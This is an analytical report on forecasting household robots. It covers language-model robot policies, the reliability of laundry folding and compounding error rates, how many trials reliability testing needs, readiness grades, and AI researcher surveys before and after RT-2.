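Forecasters who see robot data as the main bottleneck expect the range of tasks robots can do to grow only as fast as companies can record demonstrations. They reason that language models learned from text that already existed, whereas somebody has to record each robot demonstration.

Astra's results weaken that argument considerably. Zhang and colleagues did no robot training for their evaluation, and Astra still did best on unfamiliar instructions and changed scenes, where trained policies tend to lack relevant data. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra came with a new general model, which suggests that robots can now benefit from progress funded outside robotics budgets. Early in 2026, Epoch AI expected off-the-shelf language models to play a growing part in the cognitive side of robot work, such as deciding where objects belong, and by September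 one was also choosing the robot's movements.

The weights stayed fixed during the evaluation, but OpenAI may have included robot data in the original training. If it used a lot, Astra would be evidence that robot data works well in a large general model, and the bottleneck would still exist.

Contact may also be less of a barrier than the plug failures suggest. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Astra readings from simulated touch sensors in the fingertips. When a tube jammed on its way into a hole, the model could use the readings to locate the resistance and adjust the angle. Touch raised its success rate on that task from 31% to 99%. With touch, it averaged 93.8% over five tasks, about level with the best trained policies. Some of the model's apparent lack of physical skill may therefore be due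 to a lack of touch data, which engineers can add.

The same study also supports the opposing case. For each task, Astra drew its guidance from a set of 50 expert demonstrations. The 81.9% result on RoboDojo also depended on demonstrations, and the benefit shrank as tasks became less similar to those demonstrated. These methods use robot data without retraining a model, but somebody still has to record the data. Without demonstrations, Astra could pick and place objects on physical robots but could not insert a plug.

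Demonstrations don't help reliably either. In Zhang and colleagues' matched test, one example of the task in a different layout, given as images and gripper positions, lowered success from 22.9% to 17.9%, and a text version lowered it to 12.9%. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on five other tasks, where a combination of video frames, movements and written steps raised success from 64% to 86%, though video frames alone brought no gain. The form of the example matters, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an example adds little when the model already understands the task but lacks the precision to do it. A pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), a paper on a method for improving VLAs, similarly concluded that Astra was already a capable planner but that robot-specific policies were still better at physical execution.

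That suggests combining a language model with a VLA. The Joint Research Team paired Astra with π0.5 on RoboDojo. When Astra only set the goals and π0.5 carried them out unchecked, success was 5.8%, no better than π0.5 alone. When Astra could accept, change or reject each movement that π0.5 proposed, success rose to about 24%. Adding the notes from demonstrations raised it to 54%, compared with 30% for Astra with its notes but no VLA. In separate tests, a similar pairing in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reached 48% on a subset of the same tasks. If a VLA adds that much even to Astra, the recordings used to train it are still worth collecting.

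The 54% set-up used about seven times as many tokens, the units AI companies charge by, as the best pairing without demonstrations. Even on simulated tabletop tasks that Astra almost always completes, an attempt cost about a dollar and took nearly an hour. Such costs and delays have usually fallen quickly for language models, so they are a weak reason to expect a barrier lasting ten years.

How far a forecast should move therefore depends on why the forecaster expected a long wait. Someone who thought robots would need years of recordings before they could interpret a vague request in an unfamiliar kitchen should bring that date forward a lot. Someone who doubted that robots would soon handle wet plates and tangled clothes without help has less reason to move, since language models failed to get any clothes into the washing machine in November 2026. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra still gives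 the second forecaster a reason to put more probability on the next few years, because a failure rate near 100% is now weaker evidence than it used to be that the next model will also fail.

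## Laundry folding and the gap between many tasks and reliable work

In 2010, a robot in Berkeley folded 50 out of 50 towels. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot in commercial use that folded the full range of ordinary clothes. Between those dates, robots became much faster and folded a much wider variety of items, but their gains in reliability were much less obvious.

Laundry helps forecasters distinguish two measures that demonstrations tend to blur. Task breadth is how many different tasks a system can do at least sometimes. Deployment reliability is how rarely it fails or needs a person to intervene during sustained ordinary use. The Berkeley robot had almost no breadth, but its record of 50 successes in 50 attempts is still hard to beat.

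### Fifty towels in 2010

Ness (2010), in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, described how Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and their students at Berkeley programmed a PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot from Willow Garage, to fold towels. The robot picked a towel out of a heap, turned it slowly in front of two high-resolution cameras and searched for two adjacent corners. It then folded the towel on a flat surface, smoothed it after each fold and added it to a stack. Factory methods could already fold a towel from a known starting position, but getting a towel from a crumpled heap into that position had been an unsolved problem.

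The towel-folding robot was extremely slow. Popular Science's *Meet the ancestor of Rosie* (2010) reported that the video of it folding five towels ran at 50 times normal speed. Abbeel explained in *Laundry duty getting you down?* (2011) that matching one pair of images took two or three seconds, but the robot needed many viewpoints, so finding one corner could take five minutes, and it then had to find the other. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) put the early systems, including this one, at 10 to 20 minutes per item.

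SpeedFolding cut that to under two minutes. Its two arms flung the cloth out flat, and a neural network chose where to grip. The system succeeded in 14 of 15 trials (93%) on the T-shirt it had trained with, and in 12 of 15 (80%) on a T-shirt of a different colour and stiffness. It could fold towels only after the researchers added 20 pictures of smooth towels and retrained it. They also left out trials that ended early because the motion-planning software failed, though a customer would have counted those as failures.

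### What the current figures measure

Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeed on 95% of T-shirts and shorts, and on 75% of harder items such as jeans. In the company's own account, Amin and colleagues trained π\*0.6 on 11 kinds of item, including jeans, but scored the harder test on button-up shirts alone. The 75% therefore seems to apply only to those shirts, rather than to harder items in general.

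The definition of success matters too. The robot had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it in a corner of the table. It had 500 seconds for the shirt. Human raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, which the company combined into a verdict of success or failure. In a stricter test, a single orange T-shirt had to end up with its collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of practice of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice can clearly remove a known fault, but the T-shirt in this test always started flat on the table.

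Dyna Robotics, a Californian start-up, concentrated on having robots do one dull job for a long time. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) described a pair of robots that took napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and dropped it in a bin. They folded more than 850 in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. SiliconANGLE (2025) called the run an internal test, put the count at more than 700 and reported that nobody had to intervene. At that success rate, either count implies only four or five failed folds.

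The speed claim is harder to accept. At 850 napkins a day, each took about 102 seconds. Dyna put this at 60% of human speed, which would mean a person needs about a minute to fold a napkin.

Dyna also has the largest commercial figure. Rivière and Denain report that its robot at Monster Laundry folded over 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, with a 99% quality acceptance rate. They do not say who inspected the towels. At that rate, about 2,000 towels were rejected, which a laundry can fold again. But the acceptance rate does not show how often workers had to help the robot, since a towel that a worker untangled and put back on the table can still pass inspection.

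A deployment in a San Francisco laundromat comes closer to household laundry. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Weave, a company that uses π0.6 to fold customers' T-shirts, long-sleeved tops, shorts and trousers. Weave counts interventions per full load, the number a household buyer would most want to know. Adding Weave's recordings to the model's pretraining halved the interventions and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. The account gives absolute numbers only in charts, and Weave's remote specialists still step in to get folds up to standard.

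| System | What it folded | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 (2010) | Unfamiliar towels | 50 of 50 | The Berkeley team |
| SpeedFolding (2022) | The T-shirt used in training | 14 of 15 | The developers, by majority vote of three reviewers |
| π\*0.6 (2025) | T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Physical Intelligence, using human raters |
| π\*0.6 (2025) | Button-up shirts | About 75% | Physical Intelligence, using human raters |
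| DYNA-1 (2025) | Napkins, for 24 hours | 99.4% | Dyna |
| Dyna's commercial robot | Towels for laundry clients | 99% accepted | Not stated |

None of these numbers comes from an outside evaluator. Success rates rise as the items become more alike, and this pattern is still believable because it runs against what the companies would like to advertise.

### How small errors compound

Folding one towel is a short job. "Doing the laundry" includes collecting clothes from the floor, loading the machine, adding detergent, moving everything to the dryer, folding it and putting it away. Suppose that comes to 20 steps, and the robot succeeds at each with probability $p$. If the steps are independent, it finishes the whole job with probability

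$$P = p^{20}.$$

If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a robot that is 95% reliable per step finishes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it needs about 99.7% per step.

Steps may not succeed or fail independently, so whole jobs can succeed more or less often than independence would imply. If the robot failed at every step with the thickest 5% of garments and never failed with the rest, the average step would succeed 95% of the time. Whole jobs would also succeed 95% of the time, because all the failures would involve the same garments.

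More often, one error probably makes the next more likely. Amin and colleagues explain that when a robot learns by imitation, a small mistake leaves it in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger one. In their espresso task, the robot sometimes failed to fit the coffee holder into the machine because it had picked the holder up at a bad angle much earlier. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) traces failures at towel folding to the same process. A well-grasped towel could still slip or wrinkle into a shape that the training recordings rarely covered, and the robot would hesitate or stop. If such effects lowered the success rate of each step from 95% to 93%, the 20-step job would succeed only 23% of the time.

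Recovery pushes the other way, and its effect is larger than most people would guess. Suppose the robot gets one second try at a failed step, but only a share $r$ of failures leave things in a state where a second try is possible. The chance of getting through a step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r\,p.$$

If $p$ is 95% and every failure is recoverable, $p'$ is 99.75%, and the whole job succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 36% without recovery. If only half the failures are recoverable, the job succeeds 59% of the time. A robot that notices a dropped sock and picks it up may therefore be more useful than one that drops fewer socks.

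The *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (2025) describes a robot that had to flatten crumpled clothes, possibly several times, before folding them. With no overall time limit, it completed nearly 90% of its folding tasks. Time limits can hide this kind of competence. When Amin and colleagues tested box assembly, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

A robot can refold a shirt as many times as necessary, but some failures, such as breaking a glass, can't be fixed by trying again. Per-step success rates from laundry are therefore a poor guide to how a robot would do at cooking, even if it moves equally well in both.

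Folding a basket of clothes also differs from completing a 20-step chain, because one bad fold need not spoil the rest. At 95% per garment, a robot will fold a basket of 30 without a single bad fold only about one time in five, but on average it will spoil just one or two items. That is a good result unless one of the failures is a jam that leaves the rest of the basket untouched. Robotics and Automation News (2025), in a report on Dyna's launch, described earlier robot models as frequently getting into states they could not recover from during long runs. Dyna had a product to sell against those models, but the distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable failures is sound. A success rate from separate trials, with a person resetting the table each time, does not show how often the robot would have got stuck for good.

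### How many trials reliability takes

A robot that never fails in testing may just have been lucky. If its true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, a tester needs enough clean trials to push this chance under 5%:

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a failure. For 1% it takes 299, and for 0.1% it takes 2,995. If the robot fails once, the first two numbers rise to 93 and 473.

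By this standard, even Berkeley's run of 50 towels without a failure doesn't quite show a failure rate below 5%, only one below 5.8%. SpeedFolding's 14 successes in 15 attempts fit a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. Dyna's napkin run is much stronger evidence, because about five failures in 850 put the failure rate below roughly 1.2%. But all 850 napkins went through the same two arms on the same day, so the calculation applies only to that set-up.

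Many newer tests are still far too small. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) compares ways of executing a VLA's movements in 180 garment-folding trials on real robots. Each method had ten trials with each of three garments, and results ranged from 4 to 10 successes out of ten. One method folded a small purple garment eight times and a medium red one four times, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Pooling the garments gives firmer results, with 28 successes in 30 trials for the method called VLASH and 19 for the weaker one. A VLA's reliability evidently depends on the software that carries out its movements, which makes it even harder to give the model a single reliability figure.

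The time and labor needed for testing explain a lot of this. At the full 200 seconds per T-shirt, 299 trials take almost 17 hours of robot time, plus a person to crumple the shirts. The same number of trials of a half-hour kitchen job would take about 150 hours. Testing how well a robot works in homes generally also requires many homes, because 299 successes in one kitchen could all depend on the same convenient drawer handles. A common test would at least make results from small numbers of trials comparable, and *ClothDojo* (2026), published in November, offers a benchmark for flattening and folding garments with two arms.

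### Epoch AI's five grades

Rivière and Denain tried to judge readiness without waiting for such trials. For each task they looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and then assigned one of five grades:

1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: individual skills exist, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: robots show most of the required skills in controlled settings with reasonable reliability.
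4. Pilot deployment: robots do the work in the real world, in a limited area or role.
5. Production deployment: robots do it commercially, meet the field's safety and quality standards and have proven economic value.

In February 2026, the six household tasks stood as follows.

| Task | Grade | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Complete recipes, and learning new ones from a few examples |
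| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Accurate pouring, and transfer to new plants |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | One robot that does dishes, storage and surfaces |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Commercial use on varied clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Success at the first try |

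The grades depend heavily on how broadly Rivière and Denain defined each task. If they had asked only about towels, Dyna's commercial work would have put laundry in one of the top two grades. But they asked about T-shirts, trousers, sheets and sweaters, so the same robot counts mainly as evidence of what might come next. They were lenient in other ways, allowing the robot to be ten times slower than a person and not requiring it to undo buttons.

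Weave's account appeared two weeks after the assessment. Weave's robots fold mixed clothes for paying customers, which looks like a pilot deployment, but remote staff sometimes step in, and Rivière and Denain set out to grade robots that work without human control. Whether laundry has moved up a grade depends on how often the staff step in. π0.7's laundry results came later, but from a laboratory, so they would not raise the grade by themselves.

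### The 12% figure

Stanford HAI highlights a 12% success rate on household tasks, a much less encouraging result that has had more publicity. It contrasts this with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, so a reader would naturally conclude that robots do well in simulation and badly in real homes.

But the 12% also comes from simulation, in a competition that used tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K. That benchmark's 1,000 activities came from surveys of what people want robots to do at home, so the tasks are "real" only in the sense that people want them done. RLBench's 18 tasks are much shorter, and developers get 100 demonstrations for each. The contrast is therefore between long tasks and short ones, and is roughly what we would expect if errors compound.

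The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, scored about 26% on a measure that gives credit for each part of a task completed. It fully completed 12.4% of its attempts, which implies that its failed attempts met only about 16% of their goals on average. The simulated robots usually left most of the job undone in those attempts, so better handling of the last step or two would not have made many more of them succeed.

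News coverage left out the remaining context. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported that humanoid robots still fail roughly 88% of household tasks. Anyone who lengthened a forecast because of that headline was reacting to the results of a software competition. Those results are reasonable evidence that the entrants' methods couldn't handle long household jobs in 2025, but they aren't comparable to the 95% on T-shirts because the two figures measure different things.

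### What another task on the list is worth

Developers announce new tasks far more often than they publish failure rates, so forecasters mostly learn which tasks robots can do, rather than how reliably they do them. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, the software engineer and writer Newman (2026) argues that readers should ignore demonstration videos because a video may show the one success in 100 attempts. The company may also have arranged the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't handle, and editing can make the robot look faster and steadier than it is. He recommends asking which difficulties a demonstration left out.

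A clip of one success selected from many attempts is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. A robot that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a perfect robot is certain to have one. The clip is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the robot is perfect as it is if the robot is nearly useless.

But ignoring these videos goes too far. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time is about 150 times more likely to produce an uncut video of ten straight successes than one that succeeds 60% of the time, provided that the company didn't film many such runs and publish the best. Long uncut recordings deserve some weight, like the ones Amin and colleagues published of π\*0.6 folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Newman also sees value in public contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games, where companies have less chance to hide failures. He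 found both impressive feats and "a lot of spectacular failures" there.

A new task is also weak evidence of reliability because adding tasks has become easy. Benjie Holson, who devised the Robot Olympics, told Scientific American that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to need force sensors. Physical Intelligence had apparently just used more demonstrations instead, though still under nine hours of them for most of the Olympic tasks.

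Making a robot dependable takes far more work. For box assembly, each of two rounds of practice used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with a person ready to correct it. If every attempt ran to the ten-minute limit, one round would take 160 hours of robot time. People also had to score the attempts and reset the scene. By the end, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time at folding the box and at labelling it. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why lists of tasks grow much faster than reliability does.

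### Shared models and forgiving homes

The usual reply is that these economics change when one network does every task, because better data or a better base model could raise reliability on all of them at once. A long list of tasks would then be a sign that the model is about to improve everywhere. Weave did make its robot more autonomous just by switching from π0.5 to π0.6, and Toyota's comparison of general and specialist models also supports this view.

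This is a good reason to expect reliability to rise faster than it did when every task had its own controller. It is weaker evidence that practice at one task makes a robot dependable at another. Weave needed half as many interventions when pretraining included its own laundry data, so the gain came from more data about the same job. Researchers could settle the matter by training a model to be very reliable at folding laundry and working with boxes, then checking whether it also fails less often at loading a dishwasher. Until somebody publishes a result like that, forecasters should assume that each household task needs a fair amount of separate practice.

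The other reply is that speed matters little to a household if the owner is out. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability would find a large market, even at about $20,000. Michigan Public (2022) repeated one dry cleaner's estimate that a person needs about 20 minutes to fold an average load. If a load is 30 garments, a robot taking the full 200 seconds for each would need 100 minutes, but it could finish on a weekday morning while the owner is at work.

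A household robot can also be useful despite frequent errors. If it misfolds a quarter of the garments, its owner spends about five minutes refolding them and still saves fifteen. By that measure, a 75% success rate is already worth having, even though it is far below a factory's 99.9%.

The robot saves no time if its owner has to stay nearby. If it needed help every few garments, someone would have to be available for the full 100 minutes to avoid 20 minutes of work. A remote operator can step in instead, as at Weave, but then the company pays for the help and a stranger sees into the home through the robot's cameras. For a forecaster looking at laundry, how long a robot works without help therefore matters more than its success rate per garment.

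Laundry is also one of the most forgiving chores, since a bad fold hurts nobody. In a kitchen, the same failure rate means broken plates, and Rivière and Denain point out that cooking mistakes can be both irreversible and dangerous. Forecasts about robots folding clothes at home should therefore have moved a good deal by the end of 2026, but forecasts about robots that families leave alone to run the house should not move until robots are reliable at the chores where mistakes do the most harm.

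## AI researcher surveys before and after RT-2

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, three months after RT-2 came out. Both times it asked when AI would be able to fold laundry, assemble LEGO sets and outrun people in a street race. If RT-2 had changed researchers' minds about robots, these answers should show it, but the expected dates for laundry and LEGO did not get any earlier.

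### Who answered, and what else happened in between

The series began in 2016 with a survey of 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from those two and four other general AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025.

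Adding four conferences to the 2023 survey seems not to have distorted the comparison with 2022. In 2023, respondents from the two original conferences and the four new ones gave dates for laundry, LEGO and the race that differed by less than three months. A bigger limitation is that none of the six venues specialises in robotics. Researchers in industry, where RT-2 was built, were also only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

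ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed a few months later. Over the same period, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. An earlier date for laundry could therefore have been part of a general reaction to chatbots. To find an effect of RT-2, we need to compare the physical tasks with tasks that need no body, such as writing a novel. Only a larger shift for the physical tasks would suggest that respondents were reacting to robots.

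### From three answers to one date

The published dates are several steps removed from anything a respondent wrote:

1. Each respondent answers questions about four of the 39 tasks. In 2023 this gave about 250 estimates per task.
2. Half of the respondents give the number of years until the task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. This is the fixed-probabilities framing.
3. The other half give the chance that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. This is the fixed-years framing.
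4. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing the probability rising over time.
5. They average all the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

In symbols, respondent $i$ supplies three pairs of a time $t_{ik}$ and a probability $p_{ik}$. The fitted curve $F_i$ is the member of a standard family, the gamma distributions, that makes

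$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(p_{ik}-F_i(t_{ik})\right)^2$$

as small as possible. The combined forecast for $N$ respondents is

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t).$$

The two framings give different results, though they should measure the same beliefs. For machines outperforming humans at every task, the 2023 respondents who named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and those who named probabilities reached it after 34. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so the researchers give them equal weight. They did this in every survey, so the framing effect shouldn't create a false change between 2022 and 2023. But no single date, including "laundry by 2030", deserves much trust when wording alone can double a forecast.

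A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it cannot always pass through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance by 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

### The physical items

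All three surveys include the same three demanding tasks that require a physical robot. One is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Another is to assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions, using robot hardware not specialised for the job. The third is to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs. In 2023 the researchers added a fourth task, installing the electrical wiring in a new home, given a one-sentence description and whatever information about the house a human electrician would get.

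A task counts as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The forecasts therefore don't cover whether anyone can buy the robot. The standard for speed is also high, and most robot demonstrations fail to meet it.

The surveys also asked when machines could take over certain occupations. Truck driving and surgery are clearly physical, and retail sales work partly so.

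The table gives two kinds of date, which are not directly comparable. The combined forecasts come from the averaging procedure above. The medians are the middle answers, which Alexander compiled for *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on how the surveys had performed.

| Item | 2016, combined | 2016, median | 2022, median | 2023, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | about 2022 | 2021.5 | 2027 | by about 2030 |
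| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | about 2030 to 2033 |
| Win a 5 km street race | about 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | about 2030 to 2033 |
| Wire a new home | not asked | not asked | not asked | 2040 |
| Truck driver | 2027 | – | – | about 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | – | – | after 2053 |

Some of the 2023 entries are ranges because Grace and colleagues published the dates for individual tasks as a chart. On that chart, laundry comes just before writing a bestselling novel, which AI Impacts put at about 2030. LEGO and the race come after the novel but within ten years of the survey. Truck driving falls between two tasks that respondents expected to be 12 years away.

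Every physical task in the 2016 survey had a later forecast date in 2023. The shift wasn't limited to robotics, since 15 of the 18 tasks the researchers compared between the two years moved later.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues provide a more precise comparison for the period that includes RT-2. It gives the change in how long respondents expected to wait, using only those who named years and discarding the most extreme answers before averaging. The surveys were 14 months apart, so a wait has to shrink by more than about 1.2 years for the forecast date to move earlier. The last column of the next table corrects for this.

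| Item | Change in expected wait | Confidence interval | Rough change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 0.7 years shorter | 4.7 shorter to 3.4 longer | 0.5 years later |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 0.4 years longer | 1.7 shorter to 2.6 longer | 1.6 years later |
| Win a 5 km street race | 3.5 years shorter | 0.3 to 6.8 shorter | 2.4 years earlier |
| Truck driver | 0.1 years longer | 2.4 shorter to 2.7 longer | 1.3 years later |
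| Surgeon | 5.9 years shorter | 0.3 to 11.6 shorter | 4.8 years earlier |
| Write a bestselling novel | 6.1 years shorter | 2.4 to 9.7 shorter | 4.9 years earlier |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 5.0 years shorter | 1.1 to 8.9 shorter | 3.8 years earlier |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years shorter | 8.6 to 35.1 shorter | 20.7 years earlier |

The combined forecasts, which include both framings, point the same way. The dates for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. When Grace and colleagues rank the shorter-term items by how much earlier their dates became, the bottom four of those asked about in both years are laundry, truck driving, LEGO and, last of all, the video game StarCraft. (They also write that all four occupations in the survey moved earlier. For truck driving, that is hard to square with so low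 a place in the ranking.)

The expected wait shrank by an average of 1.7 years across the 29 tasks that need no robot body, but by 0.1 years for laundry and LEGO together. At face value, researchers became more optimistic about AI in general, but not about robots' ability to work with their hands.

But the evidence for that exception is weak. The confidence interval for laundry is eight years wide, so the survey could have missed a drop of several years in researchers' expected wait. Even with laundry and LEGO pooled, a drop of 1.7 years is within the range that sampling error allows. It is safer to conclude that the surveys show no sign of a special reaction to RT-2, but could have missed a modest one.

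The 5 km race is the only physical task whose forecast date clearly moved earlier. RT-2 is an unlikely cause, because it controlled a wheeled robot, and beating a champion runner over 5 km depends on motors, batteries and balance. Surgeons' work is closer to what RT-2 did, but researchers impressed by a robot moving drink cans would presumably have changed their laundry forecast before their surgery forecast. ChatGPT may have affected the surgeon forecast by making the medical knowledge involved look easier.

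Given the evidence available in October 2023, it was probably reasonable for respondents to leave their laundry-folding forecast unchanged. RT-2 had made robots better at understanding requests but not at folding, and Open X-Embodiment appeared in the same month as the survey, so few respondents could have taken it into account.

### Five years away, whenever you ask

That defence assumes that respondents had weighed the evidence about robots, which Alexander gives reasons to doubt. The median respondent expected laundry folding in five and a half years when asked in 2016, and in five years when asked in 2022. For the race, the median was ten years both times. Across all 32 tasks, the median predicted date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

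He suggests that people without a worked-out view choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not impossible problem. Such a number would be the same in any year. The 2023 laundry result fits this well, since the expected wait barely changed and the predicted date moved later as time passed.

The 2022 answers about software support his suspicion. ChatGPT came out about three months after that survey closed, and the judges Alexander relied on ruled that it met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents also predicted that some tasks AI had already done were still several years away, including poker, where a program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019. The order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks was barely related to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

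The LEGO forecasts show how little a change in one of these dates may mean. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey from 2019, found machine learning researchers more optimistic about LEGO assembly than the 2016 respondents had been. By 2022 the median was a year later than in 2016. No development in robotics obviously justifies both the optimism in 2019 and its reversal three years later. Different people answered each time, and most probably gave the question a minute or two.

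An unchanged forecast date for laundry folding could mean that respondents correctly judged RT-2 to be little evidence about folding, or that they repeated a familiar guess. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations, so they are weak evidence either way about whether experts underreacted to robot models.

### How the 2016 robot forecasts turned out

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, while the respondents' probabilities implied about nine. The forecasts were good overall, but progress was faster than expected in writing and coding and slower in games and robotics. AI had achieved none of the three physical tasks.

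Three failures out of three sounds worse than it is. Only laundry had passed its 50% date. The median respondent gave LEGO and the race a 10% chance within five years and an even chance within ten. If we take 50% for laundry and 10% for each of the others, and treat the tasks as independent, the chance that none would happen in time was

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.41.$$

An outcome with a 41% chance is poor evidence of overconfidence. However, the one robot task due by the time of the check was late.

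The laundry forecast looks worse now. In 2016 the median respondent gave laundry folding a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, or by the summer of 2026. By then robots could fold T-shirts well, but the leading systems had not shown the speed required by the survey question. For example, π\*0.6 had up to 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt, while a person who folds 30 garments in 20 minutes takes about 40 seconds for each.

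The definition of "feasible" makes it harder to say that the forecast was definitely wrong. Perhaps a well-funded laboratory could build a robot that folds as fast as a shop assistant within a year, but none has chosen to. Levermore counted only what somebody had publicly achieved. That is the only practical rule, but it is stricter than the survey question, so it makes the forecasters look somewhat more optimistic than they were. The effect is probably small for laundry, because many companies have been trying to make folding robots faster.

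Researchers had expected AI to fold laundry before it could write high-school essays, but the essays came first. A forecaster in 2023 could therefore reasonably have added a few years to the dates researchers predicted for robot tasks, although one overdue task is weak evidence for how many.

### Why "all occupations" says little about robots

The largest change in the surveys was in the forecast for what AI Impacts calls full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Many occupations are physical, so the forecast depends partly on robotics, but it isn't a forecast about robots specifically.

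The main problem with using forecasts for "every occupation" to track views on robotics is that they depend on the last occupation to be automated. The researchers asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last, and sorted the answers into categories. Computing and mathematics came top with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, and then management and the arts. Plumbers and cleaners were not in the top five categories. Someone who expects mathematicians to be automated last would have little reason to change their forecast even if a robot could do any household chore tomorrow.

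The estimate has also moved in both directions. It was 2138 in 2016, then rose 26 years to 2164 and fell 48 years to 2116. Adamczewski found that in 2023, the median answer among people who named years was a 50% chance of full automation after 70 years, while the median among those who named probabilities was a 10% chance within 50 years. For dates such as 2100, he found one large group who thought full automation almost certain by then and another who thought it almost impossible.

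When opinion splits like this, a few people changing their minds can move the average forecast by many decades. Suppose six out of ten respondents are sure something will happen within 20 years, and the other four are sure it will take more than 150. The average curve passes 50% within 20 years. If two of the six change sides, the 50% date jumps to more than 150 years away, even though the other eight respondents haven't changed their minds. The 48-year fall is statistically significant, but its size doesn't mean that a typical researcher brought the date forward by half a century.

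The gap between "every task" in 2047 and "every occupation" in 2116 is strange, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues suggest, from their experience of testing the questions, that some people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may imagine employers adopting the machines, although the wording tells them not to. If the first suggestion is right, the 2116 date partly reflects opinions about robots, along with much else.

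The surgeon forecast suggests that the 2047 date may leave robots out. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, yet expected surgeons to remain ahead until after 2053. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But if the first group had counted surgery as part of "every task", its date should not have been earlier than the one for surgeons. The 13-year fall to 2047 is therefore best read as a change in expectations about thinking and writing, rather than as evidence that experts expect household robots sooner.

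### After 2023

The journal version of the results came out in October 2025, but its newest survey is from October 2023, a year before π0. The published series therefore cannot show how researchers responded to π0, Gemini Robotics or robots cleaning unfamiliar homes, all of which are much more relevant to laundry than RT-2 was. If AI Impacts repeats its questions, the wiring item will be worth watching. The task is a long physical job done without human help, and respondents in 2023 thought it was 17 years away, so the forecast could shorten considerably.

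The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed a panel of experts since 2025. Its questions include scenarios for the progress of AI, which cover household robots. The surveys fall within the period this report covers, but panel members predict what share of the panel will pick each scenario rather than how likely the scenario is. The wording has caused a dispute because a predicted share of 25% looks the same as a probability of 25%.

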